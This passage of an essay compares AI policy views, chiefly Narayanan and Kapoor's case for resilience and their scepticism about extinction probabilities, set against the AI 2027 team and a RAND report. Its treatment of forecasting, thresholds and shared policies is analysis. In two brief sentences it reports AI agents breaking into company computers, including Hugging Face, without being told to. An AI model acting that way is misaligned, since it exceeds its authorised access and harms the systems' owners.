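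They returned to the subject after the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their forecast for jobs but argued that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, they agree that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing damage. Their policy advice therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on what harm the restrictions would do, rather than on their forecast for jobs.

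They call an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. They don't rule out such measures, but they want a stronger justification for those with more of these features. They regard export controls on chips as modest and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

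A stricter policy can require drastic measures, as it did with nuclear weapons. Governments needed a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military action to limit their spread, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI has no such bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months. A government determined to stop rivals from catching up would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the publication of research.

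They also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. But they acknowledge that people have accepted new government powers at other times, such as surveillance after terrorists used dynamite.

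Restrictions that gain only a few months can't be a permanent defence, but those months could be very valuable to a hospital that uses them to repair its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor see this benefit in testing before release. Their estimate of the gap assumes that rivals keep up. If one company's AI began to improve itself as quickly as in *AI 2027*, the gap could grow.

### Resilience as the alternative

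Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, including harm nobody predicted. Cybersecurity is their best example. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and distributing fixes faster. Software that finds flaws on a scale no person could match has been freely available for years, and it has helped defenders because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

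They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who gets advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. If companies screen orders for synthetic biology products and governments track dangerous materials, they make an attack harder whether the attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

The original essay sorts resilience measures by whether they would help regardless of how AI develops. Most of them would, including technical expertise in government, early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Others, such as promoting open models and having several regulators compete, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these too, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course. Changing course is difficult with open models, because nobody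 can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies, schools and hospitals all to do their part, and they don't think the American federal government is good at organising this. Restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the executive branch, and it puts the burden on the firms that create the risk. But this weakens their case, because a resilience programme that Congress never funds doesn't protect anyone. A fair comparison would look at how governments would actually deliver resilience and enforce restrictions.

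The legal scholar Paul Ohm, in a mostly admiring review for Jotwell, thinks they rely too much on resilience. He would rather they confronted the power of the few companies and investors who profit from AI, which he considers the root cause of the danger. Helping a power company recover quickly from an attack doesn't change an AI company's reasons to release its next model too early.

### Can governments use probabilities of extinction?

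The invented government could use its threshold because it had a probability to compare with it. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has a usable probability for human extinction caused by AI. AI has never caused an extinction, so there is no base rate to work from. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids partly by calculation, because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously.

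In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate of a very unlikely event to trust. If the true chance of an event is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% adds only about 0.0001 to her expected Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably which forecaster was better.

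The same error can reverse a decision. If the attack in the invented example would do $5 trillion of damage, the original precaution is worth taking at any probability above 0.1%. A government that believes the 1% estimate will therefore pay for a precaution that the true probability doesn't justify. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they would suffer an infinite loss if they wrongly didn't.

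One reader replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, and it's hard to see how they can know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They answer a related objection by placing the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. Ohm agrees that the burden belongs to those who predict something unprecedented. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A government that refuses to use a probability and does nothing is still acting as though the risk were low enough to ignore.

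Narayanan and Kapoor accept some forecasting in policy. They think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can help governments prepare for disruption, where less is at stake. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal. Governments could do this by funding research into how criminals actually use AI, requiring companies to report failures, and supporting joint projects by researchers who disagree. The AI Incident Database currently relies on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists didn't notice or find interesting.

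Some hope research will resolve uncertainty about AI risk, as further observations did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, then ruled out an impact after observing it further. But they had seven years and knew exactly what to measure. The 2024 essay concedes that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk from AI, "it may be too late".

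### Preparations that can't wait for harm

Forecasters who take far-reaching scenarios seriously draw the opposite lesson from that concession. If the evidence could come too late, some preparations have to start without it. The invented example shows when this is right. Suppose the chance of a $50 billion attack is 20%, and the government can either take the precaution now or wait for a sign that reliably shows whether an attack is coming. If the sign comes late, there is only time to prevent a twentieth of the damage. The table gives the average gain in billions of dollars, compared with never acting:

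| Choice | Precaution is otherwise harmless | Precaution costs an extra $4 billion if no attack was coming |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1.0 | −2.2 |
| Wait, and the sign comes in time | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Wait, and the sign comes late | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the sign comes in time, waiting is better for both precautions, because the government takes them only when they are needed. That advantage is also a measure of what good monitoring is worth. If the sign comes late, the government should have taken the harmless precaution immediately but was still right to hold off on the harmful one. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff inside an AI company therefore has a strong argument for early preparation, but a much weaker one for early restrictions that do a lot of damage if she is wrong.

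Some useful preparations take a long time. Sarma and colleagues point out that a model able to help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. To respond in time, a government needs access to unreleased models and needs staff who know how to test them. Technology for checking that the United States and China had both paused would also take a long time to develop. The *AI 2027* team found that it was missing when they wrote a later scenario.

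Help for workers has the same problem. Sarma and colleagues say governments can wait for job losses before they start paying out, but it takes years to pass the laws and build the systems for better unemployment insurance and retraining. If a government starts designing them after mass layoffs, they will come too late for the people who lost their jobs.

They also warn that this argument can justify almost unlimited spending, because someone can always imagine a worse catastrophe. The harm from too much caution is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions people never pursued.

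### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists for starting with an "if" about a possible technology and ending with a "then" that demanded attention now, as though a remote possibility were inevitable. For example, if scientists ever conquered ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Nordmann thought this reasonable question could turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

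He contrasted his examples with a conditional statement he didn't object to, the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues on its current trend. That warning naturally leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it. People who make the mistake he described skip those questions.

Nordmann's criticism applies less to *AI 2027*, whose team published long calculations of when its premise might come true, than to a politician who cites the story's ending in support of an emergency law without asking how likely its beginning is. One of Nordmann's examples from 2007 has also become less remote. It was the idea that more independent machines would require criminal codes that hold machines responsible, and AI agents have since broken into a company's computers without being told to.

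The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. She argued that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would lack ethical guidance and ethicists would have to give up some of their most important projects. She wanted people to concentrate on whatever would produce the most value, which can mean preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. The 10% threshold in the invented example follows the same logic. But a government needs at least a rough probability to apply it, so her argument doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint.

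Grunwald, another philosopher, later took a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he regards it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. By that standard, a government could use *AI 2027* to decide what to investigate but would need other evidence to justify a law.

Nordmann also called ethical concern a scarce resource, which people shouldn't waste on incredible futures while present developments need their attention. Many critics have said the same about AI. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments that tested this idea, in which 10,800 participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms,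 which concerned them more.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about biased hiring software. It doesn't show what happens to budgets, because a survey respondent can worry about both problems, while a research funder can't give the same million dollars to two projects.

### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues want governments to stop asking when AGI will arrive and ask how to prepare for a range of futures, as military planners do for wars whose likelihood they can't agree on. (Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text, while researchers directed, checked and revised it. At least one mistake seems to have survived, in its explanation of the survey of AI researchers.)

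They advise starting with investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, so governments should say which timeline they are assuming and when they will reconsider. They should base safety and security policies on what AI can do in tests, and policies to help workers mostly on changes in jobs, wages and productivity. Support for research and training should continue regardless, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

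They add that a test result alone isn't enough, because practical barriers may prevent attackers from using a new ability. They cite Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay for this, which does argue that people should judge AI by whether it helps attackers more than defenders.

The report is less consistent about what should happen when the evidence changes. Its summary calls for clear, observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks. But a later chapter warns against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. The chapter notes that AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

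The two passages are compatible if a trigger starts a review and leaves the response open. But if governments ignored the earlier milestones, they could easily ignore these triggers too. A government could make that harder by promising in advance to publish, within 60 days of a trigger, what it will change, if anything, and why.

Triggers need frequent attention because descriptions of AI go out of date quickly. The report's table of indicators, from early 2026, says models had limited ability to carry out complex security operations on their own. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The report also says that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some AI company leaders expect, many of its proposed preparations may not be ready.

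Sarma and colleagues also explain that officials often ignore forecasts because knowing an event has a 20% chance doesn't tell them whether anything they do would change that chance. In the invented example, the government needed to know that the precaution would prevent a fifth of the damage. If it would prevent only a tenth, the threshold for acting would double to 20%. Both camps have put much more effort into estimating when powerful AI will arrive than how much any particular policy would help.

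### What both camps endorse

In November 2025 the two teams listed policies that they all supported. Asterisk also records some of the differences that remained:

| Shared position | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Fund research on making AI behave as people intend, but don't rely on it as the only defence | How well other controls would work against superhuman AI |
| Don't let current AI control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres | Kokotajlo's team might hand over important decisions once somebody has rigorously shown that it is safe |
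| Require transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers | None stated |
| Build expertise on AI within government | None stated |
| Encourage AI's spread through the economy, without forcing it into everything | None stated |
| Watch for rapid self-improvement in secret | Whether outside limits would hold it back |

Most of these measures would do little harm if AI turned out to be ordinary, so people with opposite forecasts can support them. The list doesn't include licences for developers, a ban on open models or a pause in development. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise would work on those questions. Central control of AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, which is one of the things they fear most from a normal technology.

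The shared measures have not had much success either. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. Disagreement about forecasts can't be the main reason, since both sides wanted these policies.

People can also support similar policies from opposite forecasts. oliviahelens rejects the idea that AI is a normal technology but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. She argues that because AI isn't normal, it is especially important not to slow the development of defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

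### A firm, a worker and a regulator

Most of a firm's decisions about AI are small and easy to reverse. An insurer can buy licences for one department, check after a year whether it settles claims faster, and cancel if it doesn't. It should base that decision on studies of AI in use, and doesn't need an opinion about superintelligence. It should be more careful about decisions it can't quickly undo. If it takes four years to train a claims handler, and the insurer stops training them because of an impressive demonstration, it could be short of staff for years. Its security team should pay close attention to tests of what the newest models can do, because attackers won't wait for insurers to adopt them.

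A worker choosing a career has to look much further ahead. Suppose a qualification costs $100,000, including lost earnings, and raises her pay by $20,000 a year for 30 years. If she gives AI a 30% chance of wiping out that advantage after three years, she can expect to gain:

0.7 × $600,000 + 0.3 × $60,000 = $438,000

The qualification is still clearly worth the cost, even though she takes the scenario seriously. If the qualification raised her pay by only $5,000 a year, the same risk would reduce the expected gain from $150,000 to about $110,000, barely more than the cost. (These sums ignore interest.) So the scenario matters most for long, expensive training that pays back slowly. It barely helps her choose between two office careers that strong AGI would affect equally. For that, she would do better to find out which tasks people in each job still do themselves, and whether employers are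 hiring beginners.

Regulators depend on both kinds of forecast more than firms or workers do. A health regulator can require hospitals to report how a sepsis alarm performs, then tighten the rules if it misses too many patients. Some patients will suffer before the rules change, so the regulator also needs good tests before approval, but it can correct its mistakes by learning from use. A regulator responsible for unreleased models that can attack computers has no data from public use. It has to work out in advance what such a model might do, and it needs the legal power to inspect the model before the company finishes building it.
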